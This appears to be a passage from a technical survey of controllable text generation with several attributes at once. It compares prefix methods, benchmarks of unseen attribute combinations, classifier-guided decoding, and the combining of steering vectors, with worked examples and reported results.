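- MAGIC replaces the sentiment part with one from an item that has the same sentiment but a different topic. The model must still reproduce the original sentence, so the sentiment part can't carry a topic of its own.
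- MAGIC replaces the sentiment part with one of the opposite sentiment. No real sentence exists to reproduce, so the loss instead pulls the new point $\bar Z$ towards $\hat Z$, the average encoding of real items with that topic and the new sentiment. The penalty is $\max(d(\bar Z, \hat Z) - \gamma,\, 0)$, where $d$ is the distance, and it stops once the point is within $\gamma = 0.4$.

The second swap matters most for sentiment. Liu and colleagues replaced the topic parts of positive items with those of negative items. The resulting text was positive 60.6% of the time, compared with 67.5% with the original parts. Without the distance penalty, it was positive only 20.7% of the time, which means the topic parts carried sentiment.

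During training, MAGIC includes the artificial points in the classification and gap losses. For each training item, it also draws a second item with the opposite sentiment. At generation, it makes more artificial points with exactly the requested attributes before searching for the place where those attributes meet.

#### Balanced and imbalanced news

Liu and colleagues ran the imbalanced test on their seven-to-three mix of negative and positive news, and the balanced test on Gu and colleagues' sample. That sample has the same number of items for each topic but was not built to balance sentiment within a topic, so it is balanced only in comparison with the seven-to-three mix.

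| Method | Average, balanced | Average, imbalanced | Positive business, balanced | Positive business, imbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeDi | 81.4 | 82.3 | 57.6 / 54.3 | 54.2 / 52.6 |
| MacLaSa | 88.2 | 84.7 | 50.1 / 85.7 | 67.7 / 73.7 |
| Intersection search | 87.4 | 83.8 | 87.6 / 91.7 | 53.1 / 49.4 |
| PriorControl | 92.2 | 86.2 | 74.2 / 73.1 | 76.4 / 42.1 |
| MAGIC | 92.9 | 92.6 | 84.0 / 68.0 | 86.9 / 64.8 |

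The collapse of intersection search on positive business news is the most direct evidence that rarity matters, since the method and the request are the same in both columns. But part of the difference could be due to tuning, because the balanced scores are identical to those Gu and colleagues published and so probably come from the original run.

MAGIC's average hardly changes, but most of its advantage comes from adding artificial points at generation, not from the balanced training. Without those points, it scored 86.9% on the imbalanced data, barely ahead of PriorControl. Adding points only until all combinations were equally common raised the score to 87.8%, and adding them for the requested combination raised it to 92.6%.

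The sentiment scores may also be too high, because the classifier that predicts sentiment for MAGIC is the same type of model as the one that scores the output, and both were trained on Yelp reviews, so they may make the same mistakes. Human raters still preferred MAGIC on the imbalanced data, giving it 3.89 out of 5 for sentiment against 3.21 for PriorControl. The two were level on the balanced data. For positive business news, MAGIC still missed the topic about a third of the time.

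### Withholding combinations on purpose

None of these experiments tested unseen combinations. Nobody labelled any AGNews item as positive business news, but the training data included such items. Testing recombination requires removing those sentences as well as the labels.

Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Seen to Unseen*, tested unseen combinations in dialogue. Each reply in their data had an emotion and a dialogue act, such as "surprise" and "inform". They trained on 18 combinations and tested on 6 others. Their method, DCG, uses one shared network to turn the words for the requested attributes into prompt vectors for a frozen dialogue model, rather than learning a separate prompt for each attribute. This is meant to make new combinations work, because training already covered both words.

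DCG also trains against wrong combinations. For a dialogue history $d$, a reply $r$ and the correct combination $c$, the extra loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_D = -\log \frac{P(r \mid d, c)}{P(r \mid d, c) + \sum_{c'} P(r \mid d, c')}$$

where each $c'$ differs from $c$ in at least one attribute. It resembles the discriminative loss that Qian and colleagues used for Contrastive Prefixes, except that it compares whole combinations instead of the attributes of one aspect.

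On the six unseen combinations, DCG got the emotion right 70.7% of the time and the act 39.0%. Without the extra loss it scored 60.4% and 38.1%, so the loss raised emotion accuracy by about 10 points and act accuracy by less than one. The dialogue model with no control scored 50.4% and 27.8%. In a second experiment, the attributes were free sentences about a speaker, such as "I love iced tea", with 11,566 combinations in training and 873 new ones in the test. A separate prompt for every such sentence would be impractical, so the shared network has a clear advantage there.

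#### The CompMCTG benchmark

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation*, built a broader test, CompMCTG. It uses four collections of reviews in which every text has a label for every aspect. The smallest have 8 combinations. The largest has 40, from two sentiments, two genders of the writer, two tenses and five types of restaurant. There are three ways of splitting the combinations:

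- *Hold-Out* removes one combination, trains on the rest, and repeats this for every combination in turn.
- *ACD*, short for attribute compound divergence, trains on half of the combinations and tests on the other half. It chooses halves that differ as much as possible in the pairs of attributes they contain.
- *Few-Shot* trains on the smallest number of combinations that still includes every attribute, which is 5 out of 40 in the largest collection.

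For ACD, let $p_k$ be the share of attribute pair $k$ among all pairs in the training half, and $q_k$ its share in the test half. The divergence is

$$D = 1 - \sum_k p_k^{\alpha}\, q_k^{1-\alpha}$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. $D$ is 0 if both halves contain the same pairs equally often and 1 if they have no pair in common.

If reviews vary in sentiment, tense and grammatical person, with two values each, there are eight combinations. One could train on "positive, past, singular" and the three combinations that change exactly one of these attributes. The training half then contains no negative-present, negative-plural or present-plural pairs, while every combination in the test half contains at least one of them. The divergence is 0.5. If one instead trains on "positive, past, singular" and the three combinations that change exactly two attributes, every possible pair occurs once in each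 half, so the divergence is 0 and the test is much easier. A random split may be nearly as easy. On the largest collection, Zhong and colleagues found that the methods DCG and CTRL lost almost nothing with random splits but 2.0% and 5.7% of their accuracy with ACD.

The table gives average accuracy per aspect over the four collections. Guessing would give about 41%. CTRL fine-tunes all of GPT-2 on texts that begin with their attribute labels.

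| Method | Hold-Out, seen | Hold-Out, unseen | ACD, seen | ACD, unseen | Few-Shot, seen | Few-Shot, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection search | 84.84 | 55.58 | 85.54 | 49.52 | 87.81 | 51.47 |
| PriorControl | 73.64 | 49.93 | 78.24 | 50.05 | 85.19 | 51.71 |
| Contrastive Prefix | 83.75 | 80.36 | 81.15 | 69.84 | 79.89 | 57.56 |
| DCG | 79.72 | 76.66 | 78.43 | 67.70 | 78.89 | 59.27 |
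| CTRL | 78.89 | 75.09 | 77.83 | 69.96 | 77.87 | 65.94 |

Intersection search is the best method on seen combinations but performs close to chance on unseen ones. Its score fell 29 points even when only one combination was unseen. Harder pairs can't explain the drop, because Hold-Out tests every combination both as seen and as unseen, so differences in difficulty cancel out.

Zhong and colleagues explain the failure using the encodings for one Few-Shot split. Training included negative reviews of films, hotels and tablets, and positive reviews of cars. After training, the attributes overlapped in four places, one for each of these combinations, with almost no region for negative car reviews. Intersection search finds sentences that already have all the wanted attributes. It did well on positive business news because the data contained such news, but it has nothing to find when sentences with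 the wanted combination have been removed from the data.

Contrastive Prefixes lost only 11 points under ACD, and the separate collections show that even this figure combines two very different results:

| Collection | Aspects | Seen | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fyelp (restaurants) | 4 | 63.40 | 63.93 |
| YELP (restaurants) | 3 | 92.05 | 88.98 |
| Amazon (products) | 2 | 85.03 | 68.49 |
| Mixture (films, hotels, tablets, cars) | 2 | 84.12 | 57.94 |

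With three or four aspects, the prefixes recombined attributes almost without loss. With two aspects, a pair of attributes is already a complete combination, so the training and test halves never share a pair and ACD becomes the same as Few-Shot. Each topic then appears with only one sentiment. If all the positive reviews are about cars and all the car reviews are positive, the model cannot learn from the labels whether "positive" means praise or cars.

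DCG's results on Mixture seem to show this confusion. On unseen combinations it got the topic right 83.8% of the time but the sentiment only 40.3%, which is below the 50% expected from chance. It must often have generated the sentiment it had seen with that topic. The problem lies more in what can be learned from the training data than in how DCG combines attributes, and a better way of joining modules would not solve it.

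#### Chatbots from 2023

Zhong and colleagues also tested two general models of the time. Under ACD, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 fell from 63.0% on seen combinations to 42.1% on unseen ones, and ChatGPT fell from 57.1% to 49.8%. These scores are weak evidence of whether the models could write, for example, a positive review in the present tense, because the prompts named attributes by codes such as "cuisine-0" and the models had to infer their meanings from five examples. For seen combinations, all five examples had the requested attributes, but for unseen ones the examples were chosen at random. With five types of restaurant, the requested type would be missing from all five examples about three times in ten.

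The same version of ChatGPT averaged 92.5% in Liu and colleagues' test, where the prompt used ordinary words. The tasks differ, but the comparison suggests that the codes caused much of the difficulty.

### Rehearsing new combinations during training

Zhong and colleagues suspect that models overfit to the combinations they have seen, so that a request for "positive, sport, present" gets treated like the familiar "positive, sport, past". Their remedy, Meta-MCTG, makes the model practise recombination. One training step goes as follows:

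1. Draw a batch $B$ of training texts, for example with the combinations "positive, sport, past" and "negative, film, present".
2. Draw a second batch $B'$ from the same training set whose combinations rearrange the attributes in $B$, such as "positive, film, past" and "negative, sport, present".
3. Take a trial step on the first batch, $\theta_1 = \theta - \alpha\nabla L(\theta; B)$, without keeping it.
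4. Measure the loss of the trial parameters on the second batch, and update the original parameters to reduce $L(\theta; B) + \lambda L(\theta_1; B')$.

A first-order approximation makes the purpose clearer. If $g$ and $g'$ are the gradients of the loss on the two batches, then

$$L(\theta_1; B') \approx L(\theta; B') - \alpha\, g \cdot g'$$

Training therefore favours parameters for which learning the first set of combinations also helps with the rearranged set, meaning that the gradients of the two losses point the same way.

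Zhong and colleagues added this to CTRL, DCG and Contrastive Prefixes. Accuracy on unseen combinations rose in 17 of 18 comparisons. The average gain was about 0.9 points, and the largest was 3.64 points, for CTRL on YELP under ACD (from 74.63% to 78.27%). Perplexity hardly changed.

The effect is consistent but small, and its source is uncertain. In most runs $\lambda$ was 0.01, and for CTRL and Contrastive Prefixes the learning rate $\alpha$ was 0.00003. These values give the alignment term a weight of only $\lambda\alpha = 3 \times 10^{-7}$, so unless the gradients are very large, the method mostly adds a little ordinary training on the second batch. A run with the second batch but no trial step would show whether that extra training explains the effect, but Zhong and colleagues report none. The method also can't run on the Few-Shot splits, where the drops were largest, because their training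 data has no rearranged combinations to draw.

### Unseen combinations on newer models

Results from 2026 are more encouraging. On LLaMA, Bing and Shao's predicted codes lost only about 6 points when a combination was missing from training. The test used the same four aspects as the largest CompMCTG collection.

Radevski and colleagues go further and train a vector for combining requirements. They use 15 requirements that a program can check: five languages, four length ranges, three capitalisation styles and three sentence counts. Each requirement gets one vector at the input of a frozen model. Training adjusts the vector until the model's predictions match those it makes when given the requirement as a written instruction. They then freeze these vectors and train one more, which goes between two of them and means "and". It is trained to match the model's predictions when both instructions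 are written out.

The "and" vector serves the same purpose as the connector in *Tailor*, but it is one vector instead of 128. An additional loss keeps it at right angles to the requirement vectors so that it doesn't become a copy of one of them. Radevski and colleagues trained it on pairs from 11 requirements and held out the other four, including German and title case, for testing. A text counted as correct only if it met every requirement.

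They report that the trained vectors worked for unseen pairs, for pairs with an unseen requirement, and for three requirements at once after training on two. Accuracy was higher than with written instructions, steering vectors or merged LoRA updates, and higher still when the trained vectors were combined with written instructions. Accuracy also rose with model size, up to 14 billion parameters. However, the teacher could already follow two instructions at once, so the "and" vector was trained to imitate successful combinations, unlike a prefix trained on film reviews. Whether the vector would work as well for sentiment and topic is untested.

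Their comparison with written instructions also helps to separate the causes of failure. Instructions involve no training on pairs, so no pair is "unseen" for them as it is for the "and" vector. If instructions also do worse on the withheld pairs, those pairs are harder in themselves, as German in title case is. Only a larger drop for the "and" vector suggests that it failed to generalise.

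## Combining controls on the output probabilities

The methods described so far apply the controls inside the model or in its input. Controls that are combined only in the output probabilities can't interfere with one another's hidden states, though they can still favor different next words.

### The product rule

Let $x$ be a text and $a_1$ and $a_2$ two wanted attributes. Bayes' rule gives

$$p(x \mid a_1, a_2) = \frac{p(x)\,p(a_1, a_2 \mid x)}{p(a_1, a_2)} \;\propto\; p(x)\,p(a_1 \mid x)\,p(a_2 \mid x)$$

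The language model supplies $p(x)$, and a separate classifier supplies each of the other factors. The last step assumes that the attributes are independent given the text, so once we have read $x$, knowing that it is negative doesn't help us judge whether it concerns sports. This is a mild assumption for a finished text, because the text usually determines both its sentiment and its topic. Sentiment and topic can still be related in general. If most business news is negative, $p(x)$ already reflects that.

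During generation, however, the classifiers have to score unfinished text. *TRACE Back from the Future* (*TRACE*, 2025) points out that the exact calculation would sum over every possible continuation, and their number grows exponentially with length. Independence is also much less plausible halfway through a sentence. Suppose that after one candidate word, half of the continuations are positive film reviews and half are negative business reports. After another, 40% are positive business reports and 60% are negative film reviews. If the request is for positive business reports, the product rule gives the first word 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the second 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The first word scores higher, although none of its continuations have both attributes.

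### Three words and two classifiers

Another weakness appears even when independence holds. Suppose a user wants negative text about sports, the text so far is "The weekend brought", and there are three candidates for the next word. The table gives invented probabilities for two versions of the negative classifier, one moderate and one extreme.

| Next word | Language model | Sports | Negative, moderate | Result | Negative, extreme | Result |
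|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sunshine | 0.70 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 12% | 0.001 | 1% |
| defeat | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 77% | 0.02 | 17% |
| misery | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 11% | 0.98 | 82% |

With the moderate classifier, the product is highest for "defeat", which suits both attributes. With the extreme one, it is highest for "misery". The language model gives "defeat" five times the probability of "misery", and the sports classifier gives it twice the probability, so together they favor "defeat" by a factor of 10. But the extreme classifier favors "misery" by a factor of 49. Only these ratios affect which word ranks higher, so an overconfident classifier can override the language model and the other classifiers combined.

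### Token-by-token methods, 2019 to 2021

*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced PPLM, which applies the rule indirectly. At every token, PPLM takes 3 to 10 gradient steps that change the model's stored keys and values so that a small classifier rates the attribute as more likely. On their own, these steps soon produce unrealistic text that the classifier wrongly scores as having the attribute, so PPLM also penalises distance from the original model's predictions and blends the original and modified distributions. The classifier-only search that Bing and Shao tested failed similarly, and its sentiment control was no better than chance even on an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.

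In PPLM's topic test, human raters judged 46.9% of texts to be on topic, against 11.1% for plain GPT-2, and perplexity rose only from 39.9 to 43.6. In a comparison with a method that only raised the probabilities of topic words, raters judged 47.8% of texts from PPLM with reranking to be on topic, against 35.7% for the other method. Dathathri and colleagues concluded that changing the model's internal state works better than reweighting its output, because reweighting doesn't make related words more likely.

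Yang and Klein (2021) showed in *FUDGE* that this depends on what the classifier predicts. They trained theirs on the beginnings of texts to predict whether the finished text would have the attribute. For the topic "space", FUDGE could then write "mysterious ship" because those words often lead to a word on the topic's list, such as "Earth". Raters judged 74% of its texts to be on topic, compared with 45% for PPLM. FUDGE combines attributes by adding the classifiers' log-probabilities, and Yang and Klein state that this requires the attributes to be conditionally independent. They tested the combination on the second lines of rhyming couplets, with separate predictors for metre, rhyme and sentence ending. FUDGE met all three requirements 44% of the time, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned model and 0% for PPLM.

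An ordinary classifier must run once for every candidate token, so FUDGE considers only the 200 most likely. GeDi, by Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), avoids this by using a smaller language model as the classifier. The smaller model predicts the next token once under the wanted attribute and once under its opposite, and Bayes' rule then converts these two predictions into a classification of every token in the vocabulary. Words typical of film reviews in general are about equally likely under both, so their probabilities largely cancel.

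GeDi also raises the classifier's probability to a power greater than one and filters out words that score badly. In the example above, a power of 6 on the moderate negative classifier would be enough to put "misery" ahead of "defeat". This extra strength probably explains both GeDi's strong control and the high perplexity of its text in the three-aspect comparison.

### Optimising whole sentences

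Two later methods judge complete sentences, so they don't have to guess how a text will end. Mireshghallah, Goyal and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2022), in *Mix and Match*, turn the product into a sum by taking negative logarithms:

$$E(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i E_i(x)$$

As in MacLaSa, a low energy means that the text does well. Here, each energy measures one requirement, such as fluency or positive sentiment, and $\alpha_i$ is that requirement's weight. The method hides one word at a time, uses BERT to propose a replacement, and accepts or rejects it with a probability that depends mainly on the change in energy. It needs no gradients, so any scoring program can serve as a control. But each sentence takes 8 to 15 rounds of proposals for every word.

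In *Controlled Text Generation as Continuous Optimization with Multiple Constraints*, Kumar, Malmi and colleagues (2021) report that when they combined objectives in a weighted sum with fixed weights, one objective improved while the other did not, and an objective whose values were numerically small could be ignored. Their method, MUCOCO, instead sets a threshold for each attribute, such as a probability of at least 0.5 that the sentence is formal, and looks for the most fluent sentence that passes every threshold.

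MUCOCO represents each word as a probability distribution over the vocabulary so that it can use gradient descent. Each constraint has a multiplier that grows while the text violates the constraint and shrinks once the text satisfies it. Kumar and colleagues used up to six constraints per task. In early experiments, the text quickly satisfied the constraints but was disfluent, so MUCOCO starts with loose thresholds and tightens them between steps 40 and 80 of 100. This gradual tightening evidently doesn't always protect fluency, since MUCOCO had by far the highest perplexity in the three-aspect comparison.

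### Focused Prefix Tuning

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) also use prefixes but combine them at the output. Their method, described in *Focused Prefix Tuning for Controllable Text Generation*, targets the unlabelled style that a prefix learns along with its attribute. When they trained ordinary sentiment prefixes on film reviews, a classifier labelled 90.6% of the resulting texts as science and technology. The label is odd because the classifier must assign every text to one of four news topics, but the result does show that the texts resembled the training data.

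The method trains a *specific* prefix on, say, positive reviews and a *general* prefix on all reviews, positive and negative. At each token, the model runs once with each prefix. This gives two sets of logits, the scores that the softmax turns into probabilities, and the method combines them as

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(\alpha z_{\text{spec}} - (\alpha - 1) z_{\text{gen}}\big)$$

Suppose "film" has a logit of 5 with both prefixes, while "wonderful" has 3 with the specific prefix and 2 with the general one. With $\alpha = 3$, the value Ma and colleagues used for sentiment, "wonderful" rises to 9 − 4 = 5 and "film" stays at 15 − 10 = 5. The subtraction therefore strengthens what distinguishes positive reviews without removing what all reviews share. This fits Ma and colleagues' results, in which sentiment relevance rose from 71.9% to 80.3%, while the share of texts labelled as science and technology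 fell only from about 91% to 85%.

The same formula can be written as a form of the product rule:

$$p_{\text{spec}} \left(\frac{p_{\text{spec}}}{p_{\text{gen}}}\right)^{\alpha-1}$$

up to normalisation. If both prefixes model their data well, the fraction is the probability of the attribute after the new token divided by its probability before. *Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation* (2025) gives this same ratio as the exact correction for a single attribute. The two prefixes thus act together as a classifier, and $\alpha - 1$ sets its strength.

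#### Why only one aspect gets a vocabulary filter

Subtracting logits can make nonsensical words more likely. A word with a logit of −10 under the specific prefix and −16 under the general one gets a combined logit of −30 + 32 = 2, although it is almost impossible under both prefixes. The method therefore first keeps only the most likely tokens under the specific prefix, enough to cover 80% of the probability, and sets the logits of all others to minus infinity.

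To control several aspects at once, Ma and colleagues add up the combined logits for each aspect. If every aspect had its own filter, a token would have to pass all of them, and at some point in a text there might be no token that does. They therefore filter only by the first aspect. They put topic first because its filter leaves the most tokens, 489 on average, compared with 347 for non-toxicity and 166 for sentiment. The topic filter also keeps about 86% of the tokens that the sentiment filter would keep.

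Adding the logits departs from the product rule by counting the plain language model's logits more than once. Each aspect's logits already include them, so with three aspects they count three times. If the plain model gives one word twice the probability of another, the sum makes that word eight times as likely before any attribute has an effect. The exact rule would subtract the plain model's logits twice. Skipping that subtraction should make the text more conventional and less varied.

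#### Results for three aspects

On GPT-2 medium, with prefixes of ten vectors, Focused Prefix Tuning reached 88.0% for topic, 77.8% for sentiment and 93.7% for non-toxicity. Its average of 86.5% is well above that of joined contrastive prefixes and half a point below the figure Ma and colleagues list for intersection search. That figure is close to the one Gu and colleagues reported, so it probably comes from Gu and colleagues' earlier test. Because that test used different openings, the half-point difference means little. Ma and colleagues don't report perplexity for this experiment.

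The strengths also needed tuning by hand for each request. Negative sports text used a strength of 6 for topic and 5 for sentiment, while positive sports text used 4 and 14. Strengths that suit one combination can let one attribute overwhelm the other in the next, as in the three-word example.

### C3TG: averaging models, then rewriting

Adding logits treats every attribute model as a separate source of evidence. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Palette of Language Models*, object that attributes can overlap. A model that writes in a child's tone is also informal, so adding it to a "formal" model weakens the formality. They therefore multiply each attribute's log-probability by a coefficient that changes from token to token. In the version they tested, the coefficient ranges only from about 2.4 to 3 and depends only on that attribute's own prediction, so it doesn't reflect whether another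 attribute favors the same word. In a single-attribute test, their method reduced toxicity more than plain addition on Llama 2 (0.159 against 0.199), but slightly less on Pythia-12B and MPT-7B.

*C3TG*, by Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), tries to resolve conflicts after generating a first draft. It uses 17 BERT classifiers for six emotions, five styles, two tones and four story topics, and treats toxicity separately. A user picks the relevant attributes and sets a target for each, such as 0.8 for joy and 0.6 for humor.

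For the draft, C3TG uses copies of Llama 2 7B, each fine-tuned with LoRA for one attribute. At each token it looks for the distribution $P$ that is closest overall to the predictions $Q_i$ of these models. It measures closeness by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same, and weights each model by $\lambda_i$. The solution is a weighted geometric mean:

$$P(x) \propto \prod_i Q_i(x)^{\lambda_i/\Lambda}, \qquad \Lambda = \sum_i \lambda_i$$

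Because the exponents add up to one, the language model's own probabilities count only once, unlike in Focused Prefix Tuning. But each attribute's influence shrinks as the user requests more attributes. The next table applies the three rules to the words from the earlier example, with the moderate classifier.

| Rule | sunshine | defeat | misery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product rule | 12% | 77% | 11% |
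| Adding the attribute models' logits | 30% | 68% | 2% |
| Geometric mean with equal weights | 36% | 55% | 9% |

Adding the logits nearly eliminates the rare word "misery". The geometric mean leaves "sunshine", which suits neither attribute, three times as likely as the product rule does. Raising every $\lambda_i$ by the same factor wouldn't help, since only their proportions matter.

#### The rewriting phase

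The classifiers then score the draft $x$, and C3TG computes an energy:

$$E(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\,\lvert C_i(x) - T_i\rvert + \sum_j \beta_j\,\lvert C_j(x) - C_j(x_{\text{prev}})\rvert$$

$C_i$ is a classifier's score, $T_i$ is the target and $x_{\text{prev}}$ is the text before the latest rewrite. The first sum measures how far the text is from its targets. The second penalises changes in attributes that the current rewrite should leave alone. Attributes strongly correlated with the one being adjusted get larger penalties. Another copy of Llama 2 turns the scores into an instruction, for example to increase joy and humor while keeping the theme of courage. C3TG accepts a rewrite only if it lowers the energy.

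Li and colleagues tested the system on five-sentence stories from ROCStories and much longer ones from WritingPrompts. Model Arithmetic, the strongest earlier method at the output level, adds weighted logits from several models.

| Method | Accuracy, short stories | Perplexity | Accuracy, long stories | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 32.39 | 15.04 | 29.74 | 18.20 |
| Mix and Match | 49.78 | 22.71 | 45.00 | 26.46 |
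| Fine-tuning | 79.03 | 8.53 | 75.00 | 10.50 |
| Model Arithmetic | 87.53 | 11.08 | 84.23 | 14.30 |
| Written prompt | 89.45 | 5.37 | 80.02 | 9.65 |
| C3TG | 90.39 | 4.04 | 85.56 | 3.68 |

On short stories, C3TG was less than one point more accurate than a written prompt. Its advantage was clearer when attributes conflicted. For stories with fear at 0.7 and joy at 1.0, it missed the targets by 0.08 on average, compared with 0.19 for the prompt and 0.27 for Model Arithmetic. However, the prompt allowed only one rewrite, while C3TG could try many times and check each attempt with its classifiers.

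Most of this success comes from the rewriting. The draft alone reached only 65.2% on short stories, far below Model Arithmetic, perhaps partly because the geometric mean weakens each attribute. Rewriting without that draft reached 59.4%, so the draft still helped. Removing the penalty for unwanted changes lowered accuracy to 78.5%.

Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. Rewriting is meant to stop at an energy of 0.025, but the two worked examples end at 0.97 and 0.90. Toxicity on long stories is 0.12 in the main results and 0.24 in the ablations. I therefore trust the large differences between versions of the system more than its narrow lead over prompting.

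### Speed, fluency and new attributes

Joined prefixes need one run of the model per token, regardless of how many aspects they control. Ma and colleagues measured 1.3 seconds per text with an ordinary prefix, the same as with plain GPT-2, compared with 2.5 seconds for Focused Prefix Tuning and 3.2 for GeDi. The time for Focused Prefix Tuning grows roughly in proportion to the number of aspects, since each one needs two runs. PPLM's gradient steps take far longer. On GPT-2 XL, Krause and colleagues measured 0.06 seconds per token without control, 0.095 with GeDi and 3.1 with PPLM.

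Li and colleagues report that C3TG takes 1.6 times as long to run as the fastest baseline. That seems low, since they also report about three rounds of rewriting with four attempts in each, while a single written prompt needs only one rewrite.

Changing the output probabilities doesn't by itself make text less fluent. Fluency appears to depend more on how strong the control is than on where it is applied. When controlling sentiment alone, GeDi reached 97.3% relevance with a perplexity of 127, while Focused Prefix Tuning reached 80.3% with a perplexity of 20.5, slightly better than the 21.8 of an ordinary prefix.

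Adding an attribute is generally easier with these methods than with jointly trained prefixes. Focused Prefix Tuning needs one new pair of prefixes, each of which takes three to four hours to train. The old prefixes stay unchanged, but every combination of attributes still needs new strengths. C3TG can adapt an existing classifier to a new attribute in 25 seconds, using about 500 examples written by a language model. A "satire" classifier made this way was 91.8% accurate. But the classifier only lets the attribute guide rewriting. To influence the draft, the attribute also needs its own fine-tuned copy of Llama 2.

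Unlike a prefix, which works only with the model it was trained on, a FUDGE classifier can also be used with a larger model, provided that both models split text into the same tokens. This is possible because the classifier needs only the output scores from the language model.

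## Adding several steering vectors to the activations

Steering vectors need no classifier running at every token and, in their simplest form, no training. The usual method, Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), runs the model on many pairs of inputs that differ in one attribute. For "concise", both inputs might ask the same question, one with an instruction to be extremely brief and the other with an instruction to be long-winded. The steering vector is the average difference between the activations at a chosen layer:

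$$v_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h_+^{(i)} - h_-^{(i)}\big)$$

During generation, one multiplies this vector by a strength $\alpha_k$ and adds it to the activations at that layer. For several attributes, the obvious extension is a sum:

$$h' = h + \sum_k \alpha_k v_k$$

Because both inputs contain the same question, most of what is unrelated to the attribute cancels out. Ordinary prefix training does not contrast paired inputs in this way.

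The sum can go wrong because of the vectors' lengths or their directions. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi et al., 2026) measured both in Llama-3.2-3B. At layer 7, the longest of its personality-trait vectors was 2.8 times as long as the shortest and would dominate an unweighted sum. Scaling every vector to length one fixes this but leaves the directions unchanged. At layer 14, the vectors for "concise" and "expert" partly oppose each other (cosine similarity −0.45), while those for "casual" and "empathetic" partly overlap (0.46).

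### Two vectors with a cosine of −0.45

Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the "concise" and "expert" vectors, each scaled to length one. The push that an attribute receives is the distance the activations move along its own vector. If we add both vectors at strength 1, the push for "concise" is

$$u_1 \cdot (u_1 + u_2) = 1 - 0.45 = 0.55$$

and by symmetry "expert" also gets 0.55. For "casual" and "empathetic" the same sum gives 1.46 each, which may overshoot.

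One remedy is to remove from the second vector whatever lies along the first:

$$u_2^{\perp} = u_2 - (u_2 \cdot u_1)\,u_1$$

The two vectors are then perpendicular, and "concise" gets its full push. But the "concise" vector still works against "expert", whose push falls to 0.35. Projection therefore puts the whole loss on the second attribute when the original vectors are opposed. It does better when they overlap, reducing the pushes from 1.46 each to 1 for the first attribute and 1.25 for the second.

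A simpler remedy is to raise both strengths to 1/0.55, or 1.82.

| Method | Push for "concise" | Push for "expert" | Length of the total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| "Expert" projected off "concise" | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.34 |
| Plain sum, both strengths 1.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.91 |

Adding both vectors at higher strengths restores the intended shift along each one, but it moves the activations nearly twice as far, and large changes tend to make text incoherent. If the cosine between the vectors were −0.9, each would need a strength of 10, and the total change would have a length of 4.5.

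This arithmetic covers a single layer and assumes that an attribute grows stronger in proportion to how far the activations are pushed in its direction. Ghasemi and colleagues also found that the vectors for the same two tones could be nearly perpendicular at one layer and strongly opposed at another, so the choice of layer partly determines how much two attributes conflict.

### Setting a position instead of adding a push

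Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, extend the idea of projection to treat all the attributes alike. They write each activation as

$$x = r + \sum_j z_j u_j$$

where $r$ is the part outside the space spanned by the steering vectors. Each $z_j$ is a coordinate that one can change without changing the others.

This change of coordinates doesn't remove interference by itself, because adding a fixed amount to $z_1$ and converting back is the same as adding that amount of $u_1$ to the original activation. But Ogasawara and colleagues can instead *set* $z_1$ to a target, such as its average value in examples with the attribute, whatever its value was before. Without the new coordinates, setting the second attribute would partly undo the first.

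They tested this on Llama 2 7B Chat with attributes such as seeking power and coordinating with other AI systems, whose vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.87. Among other things, they measured how much one attribute's score varied as they changed the strength of another. Over ten comparisons with cosine similarities from 0.62 to 0.87, this variation averaged 1.51 for addition and 0.83 for their method. When they set positions without the new coordinates, the variation was 0.98 for the attribute set first and 0.36 for the one set second.

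The other measure was the range over which they could move one attribute's score while also steering a second attribute. With the second attribute turned up, the range was 1.79 for addition, 3.04 for setting positions and 3.51 for setting them in the new coordinates. With it turned down, the ranges were 1.55, 3.22 and 3.22. Most of the increase in range therefore comes from setting positions, while the new coordinates mainly stop the order from mattering.

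Even this method can't always move both attributes in the intended directions. The unsteered model scored 85.0 for sycophancy and 61.5 for warmth. When Ogasawara and colleagues added steering vectors to lower sycophancy and raise warmth, sycophancy fell to 51.5, but warmth also fell, to 30.0. Their own method scored 43.0 for warmth at the same level of sycophancy, which is still lower than the unsteered model's score.

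### MAT-Steer: a gate for every attribute and token

MAT-Steer, introduced by Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025) in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, trains the vectors and decides at each token how much of each to add:

$$f(a) = a + \sum_t \sigma(w_t \cdot a + b_t)\,\theta_t$$

Here $a$ is a token's activation, $\theta_t$ is the vector for attribute $t$, and the sigmoid term is its gate. The method then rescales the result to the original length of $a$. Unlike the fixed gates in Prompt Gating, these gates vary with the text.

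The main training loss makes the edited activations of undesirable answers resemble those of desirable ones, in their spread as well as their average. Two penalties keep the gates small, one on desirable activations and one on undesirable ones, so that few vectors act on any token. A fourth term penalises the squared cosine between every two vectors:

$$\mathcal{L}_{ortho} = \sum_{t \ne t'} \left(\frac{\theta_t \cdot \theta_{t'}}{\lVert\theta_t\rVert\,\lVert\theta_{t'}\rVert}\right)^2$$

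On Llama-3.1-8B, MAT-Steer raised accuracy on tests of truthfulness (from 49.9% to 61.9%), toxicity (from 48.1% to 57.6%) and social bias (from 51.8% to 60.3%). Merged LoRA modules reached 53.3%, 54.7% and 55.4% on the same tests. Accuracy on truthfulness fell by 2.3 points without the orthogonality penalty, by 3.9 without the gate penalty on undesirable activations, and by 4.6 without the gate penalty on desirable activations. Leaving alone the tokens that needed no correction therefore mattered more here than making the vectors perpendicular.

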